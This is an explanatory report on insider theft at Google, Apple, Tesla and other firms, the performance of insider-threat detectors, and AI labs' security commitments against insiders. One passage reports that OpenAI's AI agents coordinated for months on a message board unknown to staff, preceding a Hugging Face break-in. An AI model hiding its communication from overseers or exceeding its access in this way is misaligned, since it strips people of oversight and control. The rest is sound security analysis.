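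Software therefore has to do the first sorting. Google's program, WebProtect, relied partly on context, such as identifiers of a document's authors or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, testified that Ding's method of copying had removed this context. The software then had little to distinguish Google's confidential designs from an engineer's own notes.

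Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported a Google security manager's testimony that Ding had evaded the company's systems in this way. Ding may well have intended to, but copying text into notes is an ordinary working habit, and it was enough to get past the software because copied text loses the record of where it came from, whatever the motive.

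This explanation comes from an interested party. Both Google and the prosecutors had reason to present the company's protections as sound, because the charges depended on them. The government also persuaded Judge Chhabria to limit the testimony of James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer. According to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025), Pooley could discuss best practices and the trade-offs companies face, but not Google's own practices or what it did after it learned of the copying.

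Monitoring can fail because a company does not record an event, records it without flagging it, or flags it and then misjudges it. The cases include all three failures, and better logging would help with only the first.

### Events that nobody recorded

Photographing a screen doesn't transfer a file, so monitoring file transfers won't detect it. Apple learned of Jizhong Chen's alleged photography only because a colleague saw him doing it. Investigators then found more than 100 pictures of his computer screen, according to Business Insider. The pictures showed a label with Chen's name, which helps a company trace a photograph after someone finds it but doesn't alert anyone when it is taken.

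The same gap appears in two other untested cases. Prosecutors say two defendants in the phone-chip case photographed work screens for months after Google had cut off access for one of them. At OpenAI, the conference room where staff found the hidden recorder had no camera until after the discovery.

Apple apparently did not know that circuit boards and a server were missing until Xiaolang Zhang admitted taking them. It also seems to have learned from him that he had sent the downloaded files wirelessly to his wife's laptop.

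### Records that raised no alarm

Most of the missed chances involved evidence in records that the companies already had but had not checked. Ding's uploads are the clearest example, since Google found them in his network history as soon as it searched.

Google's failure to catch Ding by his location is harder to explain. According to the US Department of Justice, Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, yet Ding uploaded files from Google's network while in China on 2 December 2023. Either the limits did not cover such uploads, or Google had not registered that he was abroad. His badge was also in use in California that week. Google had an alert for this combination, and it did not depend on what was in the files, so Ding's method of copying can't explain why the alert failed.

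Zhang generated 581 rows of activity in one Apple database on Saturday 28 April 2018, compared with 610 in the whole previous month, according to Proudfoot. He was on parental leave at the time, and company policy did not allow him to work or be on campus, but his badge still opened the labs. Apple's systems recorded all of this, but his supervisor became suspicious two days later because of the way he resigned, not because of these records.

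Tesla's *Complaint* (2019) alleges that Guangzhi Cao backed up all the Autopilot source code he could open to his personal iCloud account between 25 March and 26 December 2018. Electrek reported that Cao admitted uploading Tesla files and making compressed copies of the code, but denied most of the other allegations. The complaint lists a rule against storing confidential files in personal cloud accounts among Tesla's protections, but it doesn't mention any software that enforced the rule.

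Tesla discovered the copying in late February 2019, about seven weeks after Cao left. Another employee was leaving for the same Chinese carmaker that week and had texted about being recruited by Cao. In its complaint, Tesla attributes the discovery only to its "investigative efforts", but that employee's departure may well have prompted them.

Weibao Wang allegedly took trade secrets from Apple during his notice period. He told the company on 3 April 2018 that he would leave on the 16th. The Justice Department charges him with taking five sets of trade secrets that month, and dates three of them to 14 and 15 April. A fourth is dated the 18th, two days after his planned last day, though that may be the date a file reached one of his own devices. Apple's staff reviewed the logs in May. When Zhang resigned later in April, Apple took his devices and cut off his access the same day.

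Chenguang Gong copied files to personal drives on 16 days. His employer, HRL, searched his office the day after the last of them, "in response to" his network activity, according to Neyman. He had already given notice by then, and it is unclear whether software flagged the activity or someone checked his records because he was leaving.

### Alerts that people misjudged

Google did flag Ding's upload of 2 December, but it closed the case when he signed the statement that he had deleted everything.

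Six million daily events make it hard to find an unknown thief among 160,000 people. They are no excuse here, because Google already had Ding's name and searching one person's history is a small job. The interview also offered a clue, because Ding didn't seem to be in the office on a day when someone scanned his badge there.

Apple, unlike Google, began checking records before it interviewed its employee. On 1 May, the day after Zhang resigned, its staff started reviewing his network activity, his badge records and the camera footage. They interviewed him on 2 May. Zhang denied having been on the campus during his leave, just as Ding denied having another job, but Apple's staff already knew he had been there. When they told him so, he admitted it. Apple had an easier task, because Zhang had named his new employer while Ding was still pretending to be a loyal employee. Still, Google could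 have made the same checks before calling Ding.

The phone-chip case fits this category less neatly, because Google flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity and responded by cutting off her access. But it also accepted her signed statement that she had not shared its information, which prosecutors say was false. A signed statement makes a lie easier to prove later, and prosecutors used Ding's against him. But it doesn't recover any files, and a company that treats it as the end of an inquiry may stop looking too soon.

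### Why research staff are hard to watch

Engineers can't build on work they aren't allowed to read, so research companies give them wide access. When thousands of people are allowed to read a document, as at Apple and Google, opening it doesn't suggest theft.

Restricting access more tightly helps less than one might expect. Only about 40 of Tesla's roughly 45,000 employees, including Cao, could open the code used to train Autopilot's neural network. The head of AI approved each one personally, and the team worked behind a turnstile. Tesla still didn't find the copies for 11 months, even though the group was small enough that someone could have reviewed its large transfers by hand every week.

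Copying and note-taking are a normal part of the work. Ding had kept notes since his first day at Google, and Chen backed up his whole work computer, as careful people do with their own machines. Confidentiality labels could help software distinguish a harmless copy from a dangerous one, but only if staff use them consistently. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that at Google "no one seemed to know what the system was", according to Bloomberg Government. Fondo was arguing for an acquittal, but bad labels would mislead software too. In her opening statement, his colleague Lora Krsulich had mentioned a cartoon marked confidential. A file like that would produce useless alerts, while an important document with no label might produce none.

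When employees travel or take leave, it is hard for a company to know where they are or whom they are working for. Gong held two jobs for at least a month in early 2023. According to Neyman, he told his previous employer he was taking February off to look after his parents in China, but he was working for HRL in California. The US government's travel records show no such trip. Employers can't see those records, and few managers would question an employee about a sick father.

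Colleagues also help one another without asking many questions. When Zhang visited Apple's labs on a Saturday night during his leave, colleagues showed him a proprietary chip. The intern who scanned Ding's badge for him at Google said this was a common favour there.

That testimony may explain why the location alert failed. If many employees were scanning one another's badges to satisfy the return-to-office rule, Google's badge data contained many false entries, and a mismatch between badge and laptop would usually mean someone was working from home. Analysts who see enough of these mismatches may stop treating them as a security matter, or engineers may set the alert to ignore them. No one has testified publicly that this happened at Google. But any company that uses the same badge records to enforce attendance and to detect spies gives employees who aren't spies a reason to falsify them.

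### How much of the blame is Google's

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific" and that he saw "a lot of failures all the way around". He also thought Ding had been more blatant than most. Google learned of MiraclePlus's article about Ding's presentation from someone outside the company, about a month after the article was published.

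Eftimiades was judging the case from outside, knowing how it had ended. In May 2022, the Google engineer had a clean record, and his transfers of notes to a personal account were among millions of others. It would be unfair to expect an analyst to have picked him out on that basis alone. Software could perhaps have flagged him by counting how much each person uploaded to private accounts, whatever the files contained. But a company that investigated everyone with an unusual total would question many innocent people.

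In Google's defense, it also detected the December upload, interviewed Ding within six days, and suspended his access about an hour after the tip. The jury's verdict supports Google slightly, because to convict, jurors had to find that it had taken reasonable measures to protect at least some of the documents, though such measures can still be poor at detecting theft.

The criticism of Google's monitoring is fair for December 2023 but too harsh for May 2022. By December, Google had a suspicious upload, an employee who appeared to be in two countries at once, and a complete log of his earlier activity, but it didn't connect them. Better work that month would have exposed him only three weeks earlier. To keep the documents from leaving, Google would have had to catch the early uploads, which were much harder to spot.

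### How each case came to light

The nine insider cases described so far involve six employers. Five of the nine are still allegations.

| Employee | Material | Time to discovery | What brought it to light | Had it already left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Documents on AI chips and data centres | 587 days | Outside tip | Yes |
| Zhang | Car project files and hardware | Three or four days for the files; at least a month for the hardware | Resignation check | Yes; he brought back the laptop and hardware |
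| Chen (alleged) | Photographs, manuals and schematics | Possibly about six months | Colleague's report | Yes |
| Wang (alleged) | Car project source code | About 21 months | Log review after he left | Yes |
| Cao | Autopilot source code | About 11 months | Investigation after he left | Yes |
| Gong | Missile-sensor designs | At most 27 days | Network activity, apparently checked after he gave notice | Yes; two drives were never found |
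| Samaneh Ghandali (alleged) | Phone-chip security files | Unclear | Internal alert | Yes |
| Alfozan (alleged) | Recordings of meetings | About two days for the hidden recorder; weeks for other recordings | Physical find | Unproven for the recorder; yes for the others |
| Li (alleged) | xAI's confidential files | Probably under a month | Unclear, but after he resigned | Yes |

How long Chen went undetected is uncertain. A colleague saw him taking photographs about six months after he was hired, and the FBI alleges that he had begun almost as soon as he arrived, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

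In every case, at least some of the material was on a private device or account before the employer learned of it. The one possible exception is OpenAI's hidden recorder, since nobody has recovered anything from it. Monitoring helped these companies establish what had happened and sometimes get material back, but it seldom prevented the first copy.

Monitoring software is known to have started a successful inquiry only in Ghandali's case, though it may also have done so in Gong's. It would have done so in Ding's if Google had properly followed up its December alert. Chen's colleague and the OpenAI staff who found the recorder noticed something in person.

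The times to discovery vary enormously, from days to almost two years, but most of that variation comes from how long the employee stayed after starting to copy. Zhang resigned two days after his big download, and Gong gave notice after 15 days. Cao waited nine months, Ding 19 and Wang, if the indictment is right, almost 20. Once they had given notice, each employer found out within about two months, and Apple needed only a day or two with Zhang. (With Ding this was partly luck, because the tip happened to arrive two days after he resigned.)

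Nine cases are too few to support percentages, and they are not a fair sample because they leave out thieves nobody caught. Even Gong, who was eventually caught, had documents on his devices from four earlier employers, the first of which he had left in 2014, and apparently none of the four had noticed. Their losses came to light because a fifth employer, HRL, caught him and the FBI searched his home.

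Undetected thieves could also differ from the ones in the table. Six of the nine had resigned by the time their employers found out, which could mean that thieves usually copy files when they are about to change jobs, or equally that companies mostly check people who are leaving. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to stay in the job for years, and would not face an exit check during that time.

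## How well insider detection works when it is tested

The nine insider cases can't show how often monitoring works, because nobody knows how many thieves it missed. Researchers avoid this problem by adding known thieves to activity records, running a detector on the records, and counting its hits and mistakes. The detection rate is the share of thieves it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people or events it flags. Recent detectors find nearly every thief in simulated data, but one found about a quarter in a test on real activity at Google.

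### How the software picks people out

The rules in data loss prevention software catch only behaviour that someone thought of in advance. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour instead. It usually works in three steps:

1. The software uses past records to learn what is normal for one person, or for people in the same role.
2. It compares new activity with that pattern and gives it a score, which rises the more unusual the activity is.
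3. It ranks the scores and passes the highest to analysts, who have time for only a limited number.

Comparing employees' activity with their own past behavior can show that someone who rarely downloaded files has started downloading a lot. This is less useful against someone who copied files from the first week, as the FBI alleges Jizhong Chen did at Apple, because copying is part of that person's normal pattern. Many systems also only count events, such as files opened or emails sent in a day, so they can catch the theft of thousands of files but not of one chip design.

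Google's detector, Facade, scores individual events. It represents a document by the people who have opened it before, not by its contents (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024, *Facade*). It represents an employee by the colleagues who share their meetings, code reviews and managers. The score is low when an engineer opens a document that close colleagues use, and high when nobody closely connected to the engineer has opened it.

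Google has too few known thefts to train on, so Facade's developers make artificial suspicious events. They take a real access by one employee, pair it with another employee's working relationships, and train the model to tell these mismatches from real events. In theory, a model trained this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here *a* is the access, *c* is the employee's position among colleagues, and P is the probability of each. A lift of 1 means that people in that position open the document as often as expected by chance. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the event. Dividing by P(a) and P(c) keeps the model from flagging people just because they have an unusual job, or documents because they have few readers.

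### Simulated staff

Companies seldom release their employees' activity logs, so most researchers use the CERT data, a series of synthetic datasets from Carnegie Mellon University that Glasser and Lindauer described in 2013. Each dataset simulates logins, emails, web visits, file transfers and removable drive use at an invented organisation. The designers added scripted insiders. One browses job sites, approaches competitors and takes data on a memory stick. Another uploads documents to Dropbox after being laid off. A third, a system administrator, steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to everyone.

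| CERT version | Users | Planted insiders | Insiders as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 1 in 14 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 1 in 20 |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 1 in 800 |

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the dataset and less than a quarter used version 6.2. The paper calls the result a "performance bubble", because it is much easier to find the 70 insiders among 1,000 people in version 4.2 than the five among 4,000 in version 6.2. Version 6.2 is more realistic but has so few insiders that missing one lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

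### What the tests found

Two recent studies used language models as detectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *RedChronos* for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The system is designed to combine several models' judgments of whether a log entry looks malicious, giving more weight to models that did well in earlier tests. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 simulated days of records from an invented company.

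| Test | Records | Found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CERT 4.2 | 98.7% of malicious logs | 2.2% of normal logs |
| Li and colleagues | CERT 5.2 | 99.3% of malicious logs | 1.9% of normal logs |
| Flynt | Simulated company | Both scored insiders, by all ten models | 2.1% to 81.3% of innocent staff |
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Real activity at Google | 3 to 4 of 15 volunteers | At most 10 people a day, under 0.01% of staff |

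The false positive rates are not directly comparable because the first two rows count log entries, the third counts people, and the last counts people per day. Ten people a day is a tiny share of a company of more than 100,000, but it adds up to 3,650 checks a year. Google also accepts missing more thieves in return for fewer false alarms.

### Why simulations flatter the software

The simulated tests contain an unrealistically large share of malicious logs. Li and colleagues limited the normal logs to fewer than 20,000, and their results imply that about 24 percent of the logs in their first test and 43 percent in their second were malicious. If only one log in 10,000 were malicious, as is more plausible in a real company, only about one in 200 of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

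Li and colleagues also refined the detector's instructions on 4,000 logs from CERT 4.2, the data set they used for the first test. The results depended heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged 64 percent of the normal logs. When Xiaohongshu used the system on its own logs, staff had about 90 percent fewer to review, but the researchers give no detection rate for that trial, so it is unclear whether the system discarded any logs of real threats.

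In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) tested their detector only on the activity of the 99 insiders in CERT 5.2, and 46 percent of the samples were malicious. The test therefore measured whether the detector could distinguish an insider's malicious days from the same insider's ordinary ones, and it included no innocent employees. The researchers acknowledge that their precision (the share of flags that are correct) does not reflect the true base rate (the share of all events that are malicious).

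Synthetic employees are also too predictable. Real people change teams, cover for sick colleagues and work odd hours before a deadline. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. The CERT data, which includes an email that is a passage about the ballet *Sylvia*, averaged 1.78.

Yu and colleagues generated new data by having language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations. They tested four detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the CERT dataset and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. (The paper's abstract gives averages of 0.99 and 0.83, which don't match its detailed results.) When the researchers trained the detectors on CERT and tested them on the new data, three of the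 four flagged every record.

Flynt's test included only 48 innocent people, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.1 percent. The test therefore cannot distinguish a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of staff from one that wrongly flags 0.01 percent.

In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional attacks into records of real people's activity. This makes the innocent behaviour realistic, but the researchers still decide what the thief does. They also can't include thefts that leave no trace in the records, such as photographing a screen.

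### Fifteen volunteers at Google

Kantchelian and colleagues had fifteen Google employees with an interest in security play the thieves, spending two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for unpublished AI research, source code and model weights, and others for plans for a new device, security research or the workings of a media-sharing platform. They used their ordinary access and chose their own methods, but company policy forbade them to take anything out. Investigators later matched 980 events to the exercise. Google's records contain about 10 billion events a year after the researchers remove most repeats.

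Checking events one by one took too much work. If analysts had checked the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 events, they would have found four of the 980 they were looking for, all aimed at the new device. Checking 1 in 10,000 would have uncovered activity against three of the four targets, but at Google that means thousands of checks a day.

Ranking people worked better. Facade groups a person's similar actions over a week and adds up the highest score from each group, so someone who does several different odd things ranks near the top. With ten checks a day, it found three or four of the volunteers. If the checks ran for the full two weeks, analysts would have checked about 140 people to find them.

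Google staff designed, ran and reported the test, and they assumed that an analyst would recognise an attacker on sight. That assumption is optimistic, because a Google investigator interviewed Ding and closed the inquiry. The volunteers also had instructions to go outside their own area, which is the behaviour Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade is unsuitable for catching an employee who misuses sensitive files related to their own job.

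Google had been using Facade for about four years when Ding began uploading the documents he took. It is unclear whether Facade ever flagged him, but its design suggests it probably wouldn't have, because his job gave him a reason to read many of those documents.

A thief who repeats the same behaviour for long enough may also train the software to treat it as normal. The researchers copied the attack events into Facade's training data, labelled as normal. With up to four copies, Facade could still find some of the attack by checking 1 event in 100,000, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

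### One thief among 5,000

Suppose that a company has 5,000 employees and one is a thief. Its detector catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 50 of the 4,999 innocent employees, so the chance that a flagged person is the thief is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 1.8 percent

The detector correctly clears 99 percent of innocent people, but there are so many of them that false flags far outnumber the one correct flag. Even if it caught every thief, the chance that a flagged person is a thief would rise only to about 2 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that chance to 15 percent.

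The problem is worse for events, because there are far more of them. If a detector wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of the six million uploads and downloads that Google's software logs daily, analysts get 600 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours, or a day's work for about a dozen people.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent came from true attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Almost half of the alerts correctly matched a rule but had a business explanation. The alerts covered attacks of all kinds, so the share due to insiders was presumably even smaller.

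### Improving the odds

The same invented company shows how much a better procedure can achieve without a better detector.

| Procedure | Innocent people flagged | Chance of catching the thief | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch all 5,000 with one detector | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Require two independent detectors to agree | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| Watch only the 50 people who are leaving | 0.5 | 90% if the thief is leaving, otherwise none | 65% if the thief is leaving |
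| Let only 200 people open the files, and watch them | 2 | 90% | 31% |

The second row depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An engineer about to go on parental leave may download a lot of files, work late and book a flight, all for the same innocent reason. In practice, combining sources usually reduces false positives by less. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports one system in which combining several sources cut false positives by 41.3 percent, compared with 99 percent in the invented example.

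Requiring more signals also lets more thieves through. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows mathematically that false alarms fall very fast as the required number of matching signals rises, but beyond a certain point true detections fall too. Flynt's simulated company had a third insider, a careless developer who left a password in shared code. A rule requiring two suspicious signals would always miss that person, so Flynt added a separate scan for passwords.

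Monitoring departing employees fits most of the known cases. The company can also search their old records, which might reveal copying that nobody noticed at the time. But the files may have been taken long before then, and this monitoring will miss a spy who stays in the job.

Narrowing access is more dependable because it doesn't require the company to guess when a thief will leave. It also leaves fewer suspects when something goes missing. The company still has to examine the records, as Tesla found with an Autopilot team of about 40.

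### When the software is wrong about someone

A false alarm takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time but can do much more harm to the employee. In Flynt's simulation, a colleague tricked an innocent employee, Chris, over the phone and hijacked his account. All ten models connected the phone call to the strange login that followed, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Devstral 2, cleared him because he was working normally on his own devices that day. Newer models may do better, but a real investigator who receives a confident accusation might not check for the second login.

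The CERT data include invented personality scores. Jurišić and Tomičić found several studies that used these scores to rate people with supposedly risky personalities as more suspicious, which makes innocent people easier to suspect. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) instead recommends that companies limit behavioural indicators to work and leave out personality, private activities and legally protected characteristics.

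Heavy monitoring could also make detection worse by damaging trust. It was a colleague who reported Chen, whom Apple's software had not flagged, and employees who feel that their employer treats everyone as a suspect may be less willing to report a colleague. None of these tests measured that effect, so its size is unclear.

Staff with ties to particular countries may be falsely flagged more often, even if the software has no data on their nationality. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 employees have family in a country the company considers risky, and that their trips and calls home raise their false positive rate to 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for other staff. The detector would wrongly flag 25 of them and 45 of the other 4,500, so a tenth of the staff would account for more than a third of the false alarms. Those extra alarms could then seem to justify extra scrutiny of the group, an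 issue that also arises in the debate over American prosecutions.

Google leaves private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing out of Facade's data. Kantchelian and colleagues say they also check whether Facade flags certain categories of employees disproportionately. They don't name the categories or publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how well the check works.

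## What AI companies say they do against insiders

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its security standard for Claude's weights does not cover state hackers or "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal the weights. It wrote that stopping them would take more security than it had achieved. The other large developers' promises are mostly vaguer, and outsiders have checked very few of them.

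### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging such statements comes from RAND, whose 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels so that developers and policymakers could describe protection in the same terms. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a system that holds weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.)

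| Level | Strongest attacker the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Level 3 explicitly includes insiders, which fits an employee acting alone. An intelligence agency that recruits the employee can add money, training and hacking tools, so stopping the two together presumably requires level 4 or 5.

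*Security*, a talk from May 2025, notes that developers' levels are not public and estimates that most were finishing level 2 or getting to level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts them at roughly level 3. Both are outsiders' estimates, and the second is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's risk report from that August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, the company said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown flaws. If that is right, the industry may have met level 3's requirements for stopping criminals but not those for stopping its own staff.

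Level 5 now has a draft standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that wants American developers to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The group thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches level 5. The draft's *Security architecture* chapter sets out five tiers of sensitivity, with graduated vetting to deal with insiders. Its *Threat model* chapter covers weights as well as research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. The broader scope matters for cases like Ding's, because RAND wrote its levels for weights and he did not take any.

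### Who Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic calls its current standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Despite the similar name, it commits the company to less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, as well as all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic first put the standard into practice that month.

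Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that ASL-3 was mainly a response to the danger that many people could get help with chemical or biological weapons from a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft of the model's weights. It added that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so these employees did not change the risk much.

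A single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once, which weakens this argument. The argument also has little bearing on the thefts in the court cases, where the concern was that a competitor or a government would get the technology.

ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The word is misleading because the definition depends on permissions, so it includes engineers with no talent for deception. ASL-3 covers employees without such access, but most of the engineers in the known cases took files that their jobs allowed them to open.

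The exclusion means that Anthropic does not promise its controls would be enough against these people. Several of the ten controls it lists, including two-person approval, still apply to them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against malicious employees is now one of the recommendations. It would apply once AI can automate AI research, and it calls for controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

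The blogger Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. For insiders, Anthropic does at least aim to keep central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff and by other AI models, according to its roadmap, updated in October (Anthropic, 2026). It calls this "eyes on everything". The policy describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Anthropic also aims to strengthen its systems more broadly by July 2027, although it thinks its models could be automating research as soon as early 2027.

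### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. Most of the details come from a Financial Times report based on people close to the company. According to McKay's summary in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, OpenAI adopted "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and who can discuss them in shared spaces. It also installed fingerprint scanners and moved proprietary technology onto computers with no internet connection. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* adds that OpenAI vets staff more strictly.

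OpenAI has dismissed members of its insider risk team, according to Zafar in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed that it had made changes. It has also advertised a job on its page *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*. Neither the dismissals nor the advertisement shows whether the changes left the team stronger or weaker.

OpenAI announced further measures in August 2026 because of its AI models, not its staff. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its agents had worked together for months through a message board that OpenAI employees did not know about. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) found it hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account. The episode is also a poor sign for insider monitoring, since a company has more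 right to read its agents' messages than its employees' messages.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set out their positions in safety frameworks published in 2025. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale of security levels, recommending about level 2 for most of the dangerous abilities, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that can automate that research. Level 3 is meant to protect against insiders, and level 4 against ordinary state operations as well.

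Meta said it would restrict its riskiest models to a small group and protect them against hacking and exfiltration, but it did not say which attackers it meant to stop. xAI promised to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes governments but, read literally, covers an employee acting alone. xAI accused Xuechen Li of being such an employee when it sued him that year.

### What each measure would have changed

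Splitting projects so that few people see the whole would probably have helped most. Gong could open every file in his laboratory's repository, and Ding's lawyers said access at Google was also very broad. Narrower access would have left both men with less to take and limited what a hacker could read on OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. But Ding would still have had the documents he needed for his own work, and Guangzhi Cao was already in a group of only about 40 people at Tesla.

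OpenAI has also adopted a rule that blocks internet connections unless someone has approved them, according to Particle News' *OpenAI completes comprehensive security overhaul to shield AI models*. A rule like this could have stopped Cao's uploads to his personal iCloud account. Stopping Ding would have been harder because he used Google Drive, his employer's own product. Google would have had to block personal accounts on a service its staff use for work. The rule also doesn't stop someone from photographing a screen or copying files to a portable drive like Gong's. The company would have to block portable drives separately.

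Anthropic says its two-person approval covers weights and other sensitive resources. None of the nine insiders is known to have taken weights. If Tesla and Apple had required a second person's approval before anyone copied an entire code base, Cao and Weibao Wang would have had to explain themselves to a colleague. But the colleague might well have agreed, just as an intern at Google agreed to scan Ding's badge for him as a favour.

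Apple's check on Xiaolang Zhang when he resigned shows that a prompt exit check can expose copying. The same check on Wang, who resigned earlier that month, could have exposed his alleged copying while he was still working out his notice. Anthropic's ten published controls do not include exit checks, though the company may carry them out anyway.

One control on the list allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. It would probably have stopped Ding from using a voice changer on his work laptop, but it would not have stopped him from copying documents into Notes, which comes with every Mac.

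In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that included regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices. Sweeps could find a recorder like the one OpenAI staff found behind a television, but a monthly sweep would probably take longer than the two days or so that OpenAI took. A recorder that saves to a memory card doesn't need to transmit anything, so searchers may have to look behind the furniture to find it. Sweeping an empty room also won't detect a phone that someone later brings to a meeting.

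The same plans included fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an alert that someone has done so is much less likely to be a false alarm than one from ordinary monitoring. Fake research documents would work less well, because curious engineers often open unfamiliar documents.

### Why protecting weights does little for ideas

A company could limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold its secrets, for example to one megabyte a second. Such a limit helps more with large files than with small ones.

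| What leaves | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
| Apple files the size of the folder on Zhang's wife's laptop | 40 gigabytes | 11 hours |
| A short paper describing a training method | 1 megabyte | 1 second |

The limit gives security staff days to notice someone copying a model, even a compressed one, but no useful time to notice someone stealing a method. A researcher can also explain a method in person, without sending anything over the network.

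Other controls on Anthropic's list also protect weights more than research. The company stops staff from writing weights to unapproved storage and lets only approved devices log in to the systems that hold them. But an engineer's notes on why a training run failed can be on any work laptop. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed separate clearance levels for training techniques, so it had seen the problem, but the ten controls it now publishes are mostly about weights.

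The public commitments mostly protect model weights, which no one in the known insider cases is known to have taken. Protecting weights is still worthwhile. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as distillation.

### What secrecy costs

Researchers who can't see one another's projects repeat failed experiments and miss mistakes a colleague would have caught. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, reports that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow development.

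Anthropic planned a small prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first phase from May to September to make time for more routine improvements, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built test environments to find out how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models. It has not published a figure for that loss. Running a finished model is probably much easier to isolate than research, because researchers constantly change code and ask one another for help.

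A company can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by keeping the strictest secrecy for a few projects, as OpenAI's tents are meant to do. This is difficult because the company has to know in advance which ideas will matter.

Secrecy can also hinder safety work. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now promises the complete reports to at least 200 employees and gives other regular-clearance staff a version with minimal cuts. The company said some information was too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. The change is a sensible protection against insiders, but fewer people can now notice when a public report omits something important. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten controls without saying which six.

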